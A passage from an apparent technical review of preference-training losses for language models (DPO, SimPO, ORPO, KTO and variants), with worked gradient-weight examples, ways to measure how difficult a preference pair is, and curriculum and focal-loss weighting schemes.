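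A later version puts DPO's implicit margin $m$ into the hinge, giving $\max(0,\delta-m)$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as an option in TRL, a software library for preference training. The gradient weight is 1 when the margin is below the target $\delta$ and 0 above it, so all pairs short of the target count equally, however badly the model ranks them. DPO's weight becomes small on learned pairs but doesn't reach zero. In the original version, the likelihood term can keep raising the target answer's probability after the hinge reaches zero.

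### DPO with an offset

Neither loss accounts for how much better the chosen answer is. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), Amini, Vieira and Cotterell give each pair a target margin $\Delta$ based on the difference between the two answers' rewards. The gradient weight is then $\sigma(\Delta-m)$, and $\Delta=0$ gives ordinary DPO. In their summarisation experiments, they derived $\Delta$ from people's ratings of the two summaries.

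If the offset equals the score gap, a pair that a judge scored 5 against 1 starts at a weight of 0.98, and a pair scored 4 against 3.75 starts at 0.56. Without the offset, both would start at 0.50. The first pair's weight falls to 0.50 when its margin reaches 4, and the second's when its margin reaches 0.25. A large score gap therefore raises the weight and keeps it high for longer. Other methods also give each pair its own target margin, but some base it on the reference model or the policy instead of scores.

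### Length bias and length normalisation

The original SLiC loss uses raw log-probabilities, which depend heavily on length because an answer's log-probability is a sum of negative numbers, one per token. If the tokens have an average log-probability of −1, an answer of 200 tokens totals −200 and one of 300 tokens totals −300, although the model predicts both equally well per token. When the longer answer is the chosen one, its log-probability starts 100 lower, and training must make long text much more probable to make up the difference.

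In DPO, subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities cancels this initial gap, but changes during training still add up over tokens. If the log-probability of every token rises by 0.01 and $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward rises by 0.3 for the longer answer and 0.2 for the shorter one. The margin then grows by 0.1 even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

One remedy, used in R-DPO, is to add $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the margin, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. A longer chosen answer then needs a smaller implicit margin to reach the same loss. Another remedy is length normalisation, which divides each answer's log-probability or log-ratio by its number of tokens. RRHF, an early ranking method that Liu and colleagues describe, compared answers by average log-probability. Normalisation requires a much larger $\beta$. For answers of 250 tokens,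 a $\beta$ of 25 on the average log-ratio is the same as 0.1 on the total. The two values Xu and colleagues used for Apertus 1.5 therefore differ less than they appear to.

To measure the effect of length normalisation, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, calculated the rank correlation between the length of held-out answers and their average log-probability under the trained model. It was 0.82 for their method without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for their full method. Without normalisation, margins were negative when the chosen answer was the shorter one, and the model produced long, repetitive text. A higher correlation doesn't always mean longer answers, since their DPO models wrote answers about as long as those from the full method.

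Length normalisation also gives each token in a 100-token answer three times the weight of each token in a 300-token answer. A method that weights pairs by their margins must choose whether to normalise by length too. Without normalisation, long answers tend to produce large margins in either direction, so the pairs that look easiest or hardest may just be the ones with the longest answers.

### SimPO

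Meng and colleagues designed simple preference optimisation (SimPO) because of a mismatch between training and use. DPO compares the policy with a reference model, but only the policy generates the answers. Among the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit rewards ranked correctly, almost half still had a lower average log-probability for the chosen answer. SimPO drops the reference model and uses $\beta A(y)$ as the reward, where $A(y)$ is the answer's average log-probability per token under the policy:

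$$-\log\sigma(s-\gamma),\qquad s=\beta\,\big(A(y_w)-A(y_l)\big).$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin shared by all pairs, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(\gamma-s)$. Values of 2 to 2.5 for $\beta$ and 0.5 to 1.5 for $\gamma$ worked well in the main experiments. Removing the reference model cut running time by about 20% and peak memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

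Because $s$ does not start at zero, pairs have different weights from the first step. With $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ and two answers whose average log-probabilities are −0.8 and −1.2, the pair starts at a weight of 0.55 if the more probable answer is the chosen one and 0.86 if it is the rejected one. SimPO therefore starts with more weight on pairs that the initial model ranks wrongly, whereas DPO starts every pair at 0.50.

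The temperature $\beta$ also has a different role in SimPO, because there is no reference model to stay close to. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a filter on pairs that the model already ranks well. With $\gamma$ set to zero, raising $\beta$ from 5 to 10 cuts the gradient factor, $\beta$ times the weight, from 0.38 to 0.07 for a pair whose average log-probabilities differ by 0.5 in the right direction. For a pair that differs by 0.5 in the wrong direction, the same change roughly doubles the factor.

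SimPO relies on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from drifting. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, but acknowledge that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text gets worse.

### ORPO

*ORPO* (2024) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, again without a reference model. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives the loss in terms of $p(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

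$$-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma(o),\qquad o=\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}.$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers, hence the name odds ratio preference optimisation. *ORPO* argues that a plain probability ratio would suppress rejected answers too strongly during fine-tuning. If $p(y_w)=0.5$ and $p(y_l)=0.4$, the log of the probability ratio is 0.22, but the log of the odds ratio is 0.41. The loss therefore reaches the same value with less separation between the probabilities.

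Differentiating the combined loss gives the gradient of $\log p(y_w)$ a weight of $1+\lambda\sigma(-o)/(1-p(y_w))$ and that of $\log p(y_l)$ a weight of $\lambda\sigma(-o)/(1-p(y_l))$. With the same probabilities and $\lambda=0.1$, the weights are 1.08 and 0.07, so at this setting ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning with a small push against the rejected answer. The weight on the chosen answer stays above 1 even after the model has learned the pair.

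In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) rewrite ORPO's preference term as a sum that includes the negative log-probability of the chosen answer. They suggest that this may make the separate fine-tuning term redundant after an initial fine-tuning stage. But the rewriting does not show that the preference term alone would keep the chosen answer probable, because the whole term depends only on the odds ratio, and both answers could become less probable without changing that ratio.

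### KTO and unpaired labels

All these losses need two answers to the same prompt, but much real feedback consists of approval or disapproval of a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such labels, based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. In that theory, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point and become less sensitive to further gains or losses as the distance grows. The loss is $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$, as *MR-Align* (2025) writes it, with

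$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-z\big)&\text{if the answer is desirable,}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(z-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)&\text{if it is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. The weight $\lambda_y$ is either $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label. A developer can adjust these two constants to rebalance the data when one kind of label is much rarer.

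If training treats $z$ as a constant, an answer at distance $u$ from the reference point gets a weight of $\lambda_y\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$. The weight is highest at the reference point and falls in both directions, because the loss uses $\sigma$ itself instead of its logarithm. Answers that the model already handles well and answers that it gets badly wrong therefore both have little influence. This limits the damage from wrong labels but slows learning from hard answers with correct labels.

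Developers can also split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable answer, which discards the information that both answers share a prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels in DPO, then remains. It varies between prompts, and a reference point averaged over many prompts cannot remove that variation. A rejected answer to an easy prompt may be better than a chosen answer to a hard one. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that such prompt-specific biases help explain why losses on pairs and losses on single answers behave differently.

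### The weights side by side

The table applies the losses to the three pairs with margins of −3, 0 and +3. SimPO and ORPO have no comparable values because their margins leave out the reference model. The KTO values are for the case where $\lambda_D=\lambda_U=1$ and the chosen answer is as far above the reference point as the rejected one is below it, so that both get the same weight.

| Method | Gradient weight | At −3 | At 0 | At +3 |
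|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| IPO, with $\tau=\beta$ | $1-2m$ | 7 | 1 | −5 |
| Hinge, with $\delta=1$ | 1 if $m<1$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DPO with an offset of 2 | $\sigma(2-m)$ | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| KTO | $\sigma(m/2)\,\sigma(-m/2)$ | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| SimPO | $\sigma(\gamma-s)$ | – | – | – |
| ORPO | $\lambda\sigma(-o)$, scaled by the odds, plus 1 on the chosen answer | – | – | – |

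Weights should be compared only within a row, since changing the learning rate can rescale a whole row. If an annotator swaps the labels on the easy career pair, the pair moves from the last column to the first. Its weight under the hinge loss rises from 0 to 1, much as it does under DPO. IPO, which had been reducing the margin, now pushes strongly towards the wrong answer. KTO gives the pair the same modest weight as before but now pushes in the wrong direction.

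### Why the chosen answer can become less probable

A side effect of several of these losses is that the margin can grow while the chosen answer becomes less probable. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO constrain the ratio of the two probabilities but not each probability. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair reaches a margin of +3 if the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 15 and the rejected answer's falls by 15. It reaches the same margin, and has the same loss, if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 20 and the rejected answer's falls by 50.

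Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a minimal example with three possible answers, of which the data compares only two. Their loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but doesn't constrain the probability of the third, so the two compared answers could together have 90% of the probability or 1%.

This freedom makes the fall possible, and the similarity of the two answers helps to cause it. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

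$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

The first change minus the second is $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step does not reduce the pair's margin. But the chosen answer loses probability whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. Two solutions to a maths problem that differ in one line share most of their text, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

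Suppose $\|g_w\|=1$, $\|g_l\|=2$ and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Then $g_w\cdot g_l=1.6$, and the two changes are proportional to −0.6 and −2.4. The margin grows, but both answers become less probable. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss doesn't control whether those answers are good.

When Fan and colleagues trained with AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO, the rewards of both chosen and rejected answers fell, although those of the chosen answers stayed higher. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, raising SimPO's target margin lowered the average log-probability of chosen answers, while the win rate first rose and then fell.

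The chosen answer's probability should sometimes fall. Under the optimal policy for the RLHF objective, an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, a kind of average reward over everything the reference model might write. If both answers in a pair are poor, the chosen one should lose probability to better answers that are not in the data. The fall is a problem when the chosen answer is good and the lost probability goes to something worse.

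An added likelihood term, such as the one in SLiC or ORPO, counters the fall by pushing the chosen answer up regardless of the margin. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proposed a more selective version, DPO-Positive (DPOP), in *Smaug*. Inside DPO's logistic function, they subtract a penalty that applies only while the chosen answer is less probable than under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(m-\lambda\beta\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right).$$

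While the penalty is active, it reduces the margin that the loss uses, which raises the pair's weight, and it multiplies the push on the chosen answer by $1+\lambda$. For the pair whose log-probabilities fell by 20 and 50, the penalty is 2 when $\lambda=1$, so the effective margin drops from 3 to 1 and the weight rises from 0.05 to 0.27. In the gradient example, the changes become +0.4 for the chosen answer and −0.8 for the rejected one, so the chosen answer gains probability again.

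Other losses set an absolute level for each answer. *Cal-DPO* (2024) adds squared terms that pull the chosen answer's log-ratio towards a fixed positive value and the rejected one's towards the matching negative value. All these remedies depend on the chosen answer being worth imitating. If the label is wrong or both answers are poor, they raise a bad answer's probability or stop it from falling.

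### What the unifying frameworks establish

Tang and colleagues' framework covers any loss that is a convex function of the margin and slopes downwards at zero. They prove that the policy that minimises such a loss is also the best policy, given the KL penalty, for the reward function that minimises the same kind of loss. DPO's link to RLHF therefore also holds for the squared and hinge losses. However, the losses lead to different reward functions, and so to different optimal policies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic loss recovers the underlying reward, while the squared loss recovers the probability of beating an average answer from the data.

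The framework also explains why $\beta$ means different things in different losses. Near a margin of zero, any smooth loss is approximately

$$f(m)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,m+\tfrac12f''(0)\,m^2.$$

The linear term pushes the margin up, and the squared term keeps the policy close to the reference model. The ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ is 1/2 for DPO and 2 for IPO in the form $(m-\tfrac12)^2$, so DPO needs a $\beta$ four times as large as IPO's $\tau$ for similar behaviour early in training. Comparing the two at the same value would mix the effect of the loss with the effect of different regularisation strengths. Tang and colleagues found in summarisation experiments that the losses gave similar trade-offs between quality and drift once $\beta$ was tuned.

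The theorem concerns the global minimum, which real training may not reach. During training, these losses restrain the policy only on answers in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to the policy's own answers. Tang and colleagues give an example in which the restraint on the dataset tightens without reducing the KL divergence. Their framework also leaves out likelihood terms, so it covers only the hinge part of SLiC and does not fully describe ORPO.

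Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, instead keep DPO's logistic loss and replace the reference model with a general prior $\zeta$, so that the implicit reward becomes $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\zeta)$. Setting $\zeta$ to the reference model gives DPO, and adding a factor that shrinks with length gives R-DPO. To recover SimPO, however, the prior must contain the policy itself, raised to the power $1-1/|y|$. They derive the best policy with the prior held fixed, so the derivation doesn't carry over directly to a prior that changes with the policy. Allowing such priors also makes it possible to reproduce almost any reward $q(y)$, by setting $\zeta\propto\pi_\theta e^{-q/\beta}$. We therefore learn little about what SimPO optimises from fitting it into the framework. They describe the framework as work in progress.

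Ethayarajh and colleagues group these methods differently. Their class of "human-aware losses" includes DPO, KTO and a form of PPO, which all value an answer relative to a reference point. It excludes the original SLiC, whose loss still depends on the model when the policy and the reference model are identical. Whether two methods belong to the same family therefore depends on the property used to group them, and none of these classifications determines which pairs should get more weight.

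## Measuring how difficult a pair is

Researchers have measured a pair's difficulty using the implicit margin, the gap between an outside judge's scores for the two responses, the point in training at which a model learns the pair without training on it, and properties of the prompt. These measures often rank the same pairs differently, partly because pairs can be hard for different reasons.

### Three kinds of hard pair

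Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked the pairs in a small, curated dataset by how badly Mistral 7B predicted their labels after training on other pairs. The prompt in one of the three hardest pairs asks whether a short passage implies that people must pay for World Cup tickets. The rejected answer is "Yes." The chosen answer says enthusiastically that the World Cup sounds fun but doesn't pick any of the options. Gao, Li and colleagues regard this pair as mislabelled.

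Other pairs have correct labels but are too hard for the model. In one, at about the 60th percentile of difficulty, the task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen answer is right, while the rejected one miscopies both numbers and gives a different total. A model that cannot add long numbers has no good basis for choosing between them. Another pair of similar difficulty involves translating from Japanese into Filipino.

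The two answers in a pair can also be nearly equal in quality. *Uni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both answers correctly solve $3^{x-2}=9^x$, and the chosen one also checks its solution. The label is defensible, but a model can learn little from it.

Ideally, training would discard or reverse the World Cup label, use the addition pair if the model can learn from it, and give little weight to the equation pair.

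### The implicit margin

DPO computes the implicit margin of every pair it trains on, so using the margin to measure difficulty requires no extra computation. The margin also reflects what is hard for the current model. But all three kinds of hard pair can have a low margin, and margins from different steps are not comparable. In a run that uses each pair once, a pair in the first batch has a margin of zero however easy it is. In later passes through the data, a high margin may only mean that the model has memorised the label.

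A model that has already had preference training can score all the pairs at once. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, did this with a Llama 3 model and the same model before preference training. Each pair took four forward passes, one for each answer under each model. They then trained a different model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, arguing that these pairs produce large gradients and so the model learns most from them.

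Qi and colleagues' argument assumes that margins are not negative, which they expect of well-labelled data. But they rank pairs by the signed margin, so the pairs most likely to be mislabelled, those with the most negative margins, come first. They acknowledge that the selected data may also inherit the scoring model's biases.

Evidence is mixed on how well one model's scores transfer to another. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Less is More* that the implicit margins of Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly. They could therefore save computation by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 random pairs and using it to score whole datasets for larger models. Gao and colleagues found that ordering the data by a 3-billion-parameter model's difficulty scores helped a 7-billion-parameter model somewhat, but ordering it by the larger model's own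 scores worked better.

### The learned step and validation loss

Gao and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on when a pair happened to appear in training. They therefore followed the margins of held-out pairs, which the model never trains on. If $m_t$ is a pair's implicit margin after training step $t$, its learned step is

$$\mathrm{LS}(x,y_w,y_l)=\min\{t_0:\ m_t>0.4\ \text{ for all } t>t_0\}.$$

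If the margin passes 0.4 at step 200, then dips below it and stays above it only after step 350, the learned step is 350. At a margin of 0.4, the implicit rewards give the labelled preference a probability of 60%. With $\beta=0.01$, the value in the training experiments, the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities must shift by 40 to reach that margin.

One experiment measured the learned steps of 300 UltraFeedback test pairs in four models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters. Each model had 10 training runs, each on a different sample of the training data. The learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the models learned the pairs in a consistent order across runs. A pair that one model learned late was usually late for the others too, so chance in the training data or the random seed cannot explain most of the differences.

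Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, which is too expensive for a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues therefore used validation loss as a substitute. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and used each model to score the half it had not seen. The validation loss of a pair is the ordinary DPO loss under such a model,

$$\mathrm{VL}(x,y_w,y_l)=-\log\sigma(\hat m),$$

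where $\hat m$ is the pair's implicit margin under the model trained on the other half. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the three losses for each pair. The procedure trains six extra models on half the data each, which is equivalent to three full training runs before the real one begins.

For the four models, the correlation between the average learned step and the average validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93. Validation loss is therefore a good substitute for the learned step, but the correlation is not independent evidence that either one measures difficulty, because both are computed from the margins of held-out pairs. Averaging over runs also removes much of the noise that would lower the correlation.

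Validation loss is also closely related to the margin that Qi and colleagues used. For any one scoring model, the loss falls as the margin rises, so both measures give the same difficulty ranking. But Gao and colleagues drop the hardest pairs, while Qi and colleagues train only on those.

### Why models learn some pairs late

Label errors could be the cause of a consistent order, because every model would learn mislabelled pairs late. To test this, Gao and colleagues sorted the small dataset by validation loss and reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause.

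Reversing the labels of all the hardest pairs can only rule out a high rate of errors. If 30% of those pairs were mislabelled, the reversal would correct that 30% and spoil the other 70%. A more selective test on UltraFeedback reversed only the labels that contradicted a reward model's scores. This raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama 3 8B. These small gains also suggest that label errors are a minor factor, although the reward model must have missed some.

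Gao and colleagues argue instead that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their main evidence is that larger models did best when training included a larger share of the hard pairs. Their own examples suggest another explanation for some pairs. The rejected answers in the three easiest pairs are full of giggling and baby talk, and the chosen answer in the World Cup pair has a similar style. A model that has learned from other pairs to avoid this style will rank the World Cup answers against their label, even if the question is within its capacity.

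An experiment by Deng, Zhong and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained separate models on the pairs with the most positive, near-zero and most negative implicit margins. The loss fell as fast on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, and stayed higher on those near zero. So a model can quickly fit the pairs that look hardest when no other pairs contradict them. But training on only the most negative pairs harmed performance. With 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, it gave a win rate of 37% on the original AlpacaEval, compared with 83% for random pairs and 90% for the most positive.

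A model can fit a pair quickly without having the skill the pair requires. For example, it could memorise which of two long sums is labelled "chosen" without learning to add. High validation loss on a pair shows that the model did not learn to predict its label from the rest of the data. The label may be wrong or conflict with other labels, or the task may be too hard.

### An outside judge's score gap

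When a dataset includes its judge's ratings, as UltraFeedback does, calculating the score gap takes only a subtraction. Otherwise a judge has to score both answers in every pair. The scores don't depend on the model being trained, so they can be reused for any model, but they can't measure how difficult a pair is for a particular one.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports a gap of less than 1 point for about half the pairs in UltraFeedback and in the small dataset that Gao and colleagues studied. It counts an UltraFeedback pair as difficult only if the gap is below 0.5, which leaves 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs. The share of UltraFeedback pairs that count as difficult is therefore 12% with a cutoff of 0.5 and about 50% with a cutoff of 1.

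The gap is a good way to find near ties such as the equation pair. It can't be used to find wrong labels if the same scores determined the labels, because the chosen answer always has the higher score. A second judge can score the rejected answer higher, but its gaps may be unreliable. Deng, Zhong and colleagues looked at pairs built from the answers that one reward model scored furthest apart. Another reward model, with similar accuracy on a standard benchmark, scored some of these pairs as near ties.

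Two answers with a large score gap may differ in length, style or format as well as quality, so a model trained on them may learn the wrong lesson. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) therefore combines the gap with a measure of the distance between the answers. A pair rates highly if its answers differ greatly in score but little in other ways.

### The complexity of the prompt

Some measures ignore the pair of answers and ask how hard the prompt is. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, have the model write ten answers to each prompt and measure how much their perplexity varies. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so text that a model finds predictable has a low perplexity. Prompt complexity is the standard deviation

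$$\mathrm{PC}(x)=\operatorname{SD}_{i=1,\dots,10}\Big(p_{\mathrm{LM}}\big(y^{(i)}\mid x\big)^{-1/|y^{(i)}|}\Big),$$

where $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the probability under a fixed outside model, Llama 2 7B. If all ten answers have a perplexity of 3, the complexity is 0. If five have a perplexity of 3 and five of 9, it is 3.

Scoring UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts in this way took about 18 hours on one A100 GPU. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings of prompt complexity and only 0.31 with prompt length, so they reflect more than the number of words. But a high score may mean that a prompt is open-ended rather than hard. For example, a request for a poem allows many answers without being hard. The long addition problem has one short answer and could get a low score even if the model always got it wrong.

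*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) measures a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of its sampled answers, with a lower average indicating a harder prompt. The rewards are already available because the method uses them to pair the highest- and lowest-scoring samples. The difficulty ranking transfers to some extent between language models and between reward models. However, a low average may reflect a reward model's bias against a topic or format rather than the prompt's difficulty.

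### How far the measures agree

Peng and colleagues compared the score gap with the implicit margin directly. They trained a Qwen2.5-Math model on half of a set of maths pairs and calculated its margins on the other half. The Pearson correlation with the score gap was 0.08 and the rank correlation 0.07. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, with a general Qwen2.5 7B model, the rank correlation was again 0.08. Four of their maths pairs show how the two measures can diverge:

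| Problem | The two answers | Score gap | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an event of probability 5/9 does not happen | Both subtract 5/9 from 1 | 2.10 | 0.37 |
| Reflection of the origin in the line $x-2y+2=0$ | Only the chosen one is right | 9.76 | 0.36 |
| Solution of $3^{x-2}=9^x$ | Both are right; the chosen one checks its result | 2.66 | −0.40 |
| $y$-intercept of $5x-2y-10=0$ | Only the chosen one is right | 9.90 | −0.18 |

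By margin alone, the equation pair is harder than the intercept pair, but the score gap shows that the model's mistake on the intercept pair matters far more. The score gap is almost the same for the reflection and intercept pairs, although the model ranks the reflection pair correctly and the intercept pair incorrectly.

The judge and the model can still often agree on which answer is better despite the low correlations. Both measures subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's, so the correlation only shows whether larger gaps in the judge's scores go with larger margins in the model's. It could be zero even if both favoured the chosen answer in every pair. DPO's loss ignores the size of the judge's gap, so it does not directly train the model to give clearer preferences larger margins.

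Other comparisons gave similar results. Deng, Zhong and colleagues found minimal correlation between a reward model's score gaps and implicit margins on four datasets. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss. The difficult pairs tended to have longer answers and more negative score gaps, but the three groups overlapped heavily on both measures.

The correlation may partly depend on the training method. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats a high correlation as a sign that a model has learned how strong preferences are, and compares several DPO variants on this basis. The variant that ranked the most test pairs correctly had a Pearson correlation well below the highest, so better rankings do not guarantee that margins match the judge's gaps.

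### A curriculum based on two measures

Li, Geng and colleagues combined prompt complexity with what they call pairwise distinguishability, the absolute score gap between the answers. The correlation between the two was 0.12 on UltraFeedback and 0.08 on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human rankings. They divided each measure into three levels, giving nine cells. On UltraFeedback, standard DPO's win rate against the model it started from was 22.2 percentage points lower in the hardest cell (complex prompts with small gaps) than in the easiest. At the same level of score gap, prompt complexity made a difference of up to 15 points.

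They used the grid to build a curriculum, in which training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. The best fixed order went diagonally through the grid, so both kinds of difficulty rose together. In a self-paced version, the next cell was the one where the model's validation loss was falling fastest. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, averaged over five random seeds.

| Order of the pairs | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
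|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.2 | 28.6 |
| Stages with random pairs | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| By prompt complexity | 35.9 | 29.3 |
| By score gap | 38.5 | 32.1 |
| By both, diagonally | 41.2 | 35.1 |
| By both, self-paced | 41.8 | 35.6 |

The comparison with random stages is the most informative, because every curriculum also updated the reference model during training. Random stages did slightly worse than standard DPO, so the gains must come from the order. Prompt complexity helped little by itself but added almost 3 points on Arena-Hard when combined with the score gap. The self-paced version's further gain was within the variation between seeds. Human annotators preferred the diagonal curriculum's answers in 51.7% of comparisons and the score-gap curriculum's in 32.3%.

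Li, Geng and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that small score gaps keep implicit margins close to zero, and that this makes DPO's gradient weights vary widely between 0 and 1. But margins between −0.5 and 0.5 give weights between 0.62 and 0.38, which is a narrow range. *Uni-DPO* also reports near-zero correlations between score gaps and margins, so small gaps do not necessarily mean small margins.

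A curriculum changes when the model sees a pair, while a pair weight changes how much the pair counts, but the two can overlap in practice. Li, Geng and colleagues used a learning rate that decays during training. If one decay covers all the stages, the hard pairs at the end get smaller updates, so some of the curriculum's benefit might come from giving those pairs less weight.

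## More weight on pairs the model has not yet learned

Once a model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, further training on that pair does little to improve the model. The loss can still fall, but mainly because the model's confidence increases on a label it already fits. This is the reason to give more weight to pairs the model has not yet learned. DPO already does this to some extent, and the methods in this section do it more strongly. FocalPO, although named after focal loss, does the opposite and gives more weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

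Peng and colleagues looked for overfitting directly. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on UltraFeedback with a pair weight that favoured large score gaps, whether or not the model had already learned the pair. The loss on held-out pairs fell and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. When they added a second weight that shrank as the model learned a pair, both losses fell throughout training. The second weight also makes many updates smaller, so some of the benefit may come from slower training, in which case stopping early would provide that part too.

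### Focal loss

The second weight is based on focal loss, which comes from object detection. A detector of the kind that Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) studied in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* checks about 100,000 candidate locations in each image, and almost all of them are background. Each easy background location adds only a small loss, but together they can outweigh the few locations that contain an object. Lin and colleagues therefore multiplied the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes surer of the right class:

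$$\mathrm{FL}(p)=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p.$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives the ordinary loss. With $\gamma=2$, the loss is 100 times smaller than the ordinary loss for an example at $p=0.9$, but only 4 times smaller at $p=0.5$. Using $\gamma=2$ raised average precision on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, from 31.1 to 34.0. With a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of a method that trains only on the highest-loss locations.

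Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to examples with large errors in case they are outliers. Focal loss gives less weight to examples with small errors, so it suits data whose labels are mostly right. Preference labels are less reliable, and preference data lacks the extreme class imbalance that motivated focal loss. But many easy pairs could still outweigh a few hard ones.

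The exact formula matters little. Lin and colleagues got nearly the same precision, 33.9, from the ordinary logistic loss with its input multiplied by 4 and the result divided by 4. In DPO, multiplying the margin by 4 is equivalent to multiplying the temperature $\beta$ by 4. Raising $\beta$ therefore affects learned pairs much as focal loss does, but it also changes how closely training holds the policy to the reference model.

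### The focal gradient in DPO

To apply focal loss to DPO, replace $p$ with $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the implicit rewards give the labelled preference. The loss on a pair is then the DPO loss multiplied by a pair weight $s(m)=(1-\sigma(m))^\gamma$. This weight depends on the model, so its derivative also enters the gradient:

$$s'(m)=-\gamma\,\sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))^{\gamma}.$$

The product rule gives the gradient weight

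$$(1-\sigma(m))^{\gamma}\,\big[\,1-\sigma(m)-\gamma\,\sigma(m)\log\sigma(m)\,\big].$$

The first two terms in the bracket are DPO's own weight. The last term comes from differentiating the pair weight, and it is positive because $\log\sigma(m)$ is negative. Raising the margin lowers both the DPO loss and the pair weight, so the two parts of the gradient have the same sign. With the pair weight $\sigma(m)$, by contrast, differentiating the weight could reverse the update.

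| Implicit margin | DPO | Focal, $\gamma=1$ | Focal, $\gamma=3$ | Focal, $\gamma=3$, pair weight held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |

With $\gamma=3$, the pair at −3 has about 60,000 times the weight of the pair at +3, compared with 20 times under DPO. Nearly all of the difference comes from the learned pair, whose weight falls almost to zero. Every pair still starts at the same weight, now 0.19, but if the model comes to misrank a pair, its weight can rise to about six times that value, compared with twice the starting weight under DPO.

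The same applies to wrong labels. If an annotator swaps the labels on the easy career pair, its weight rises from 0.00002 to 1.20. Focal loss therefore makes it more important to have another way to tell which pairs to trust.

### How Uni-DPO combines two weights

Peng and colleagues take that sign from a judge's scores. Uni-DPO, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, multiplies the DPO loss by a quality weight and a performance weight, then adds a likelihood term:

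$$-\,w_{\mathrm{qual}}\,w_{\mathrm{perf}}\,\log\sigma(\bar m)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}.$$

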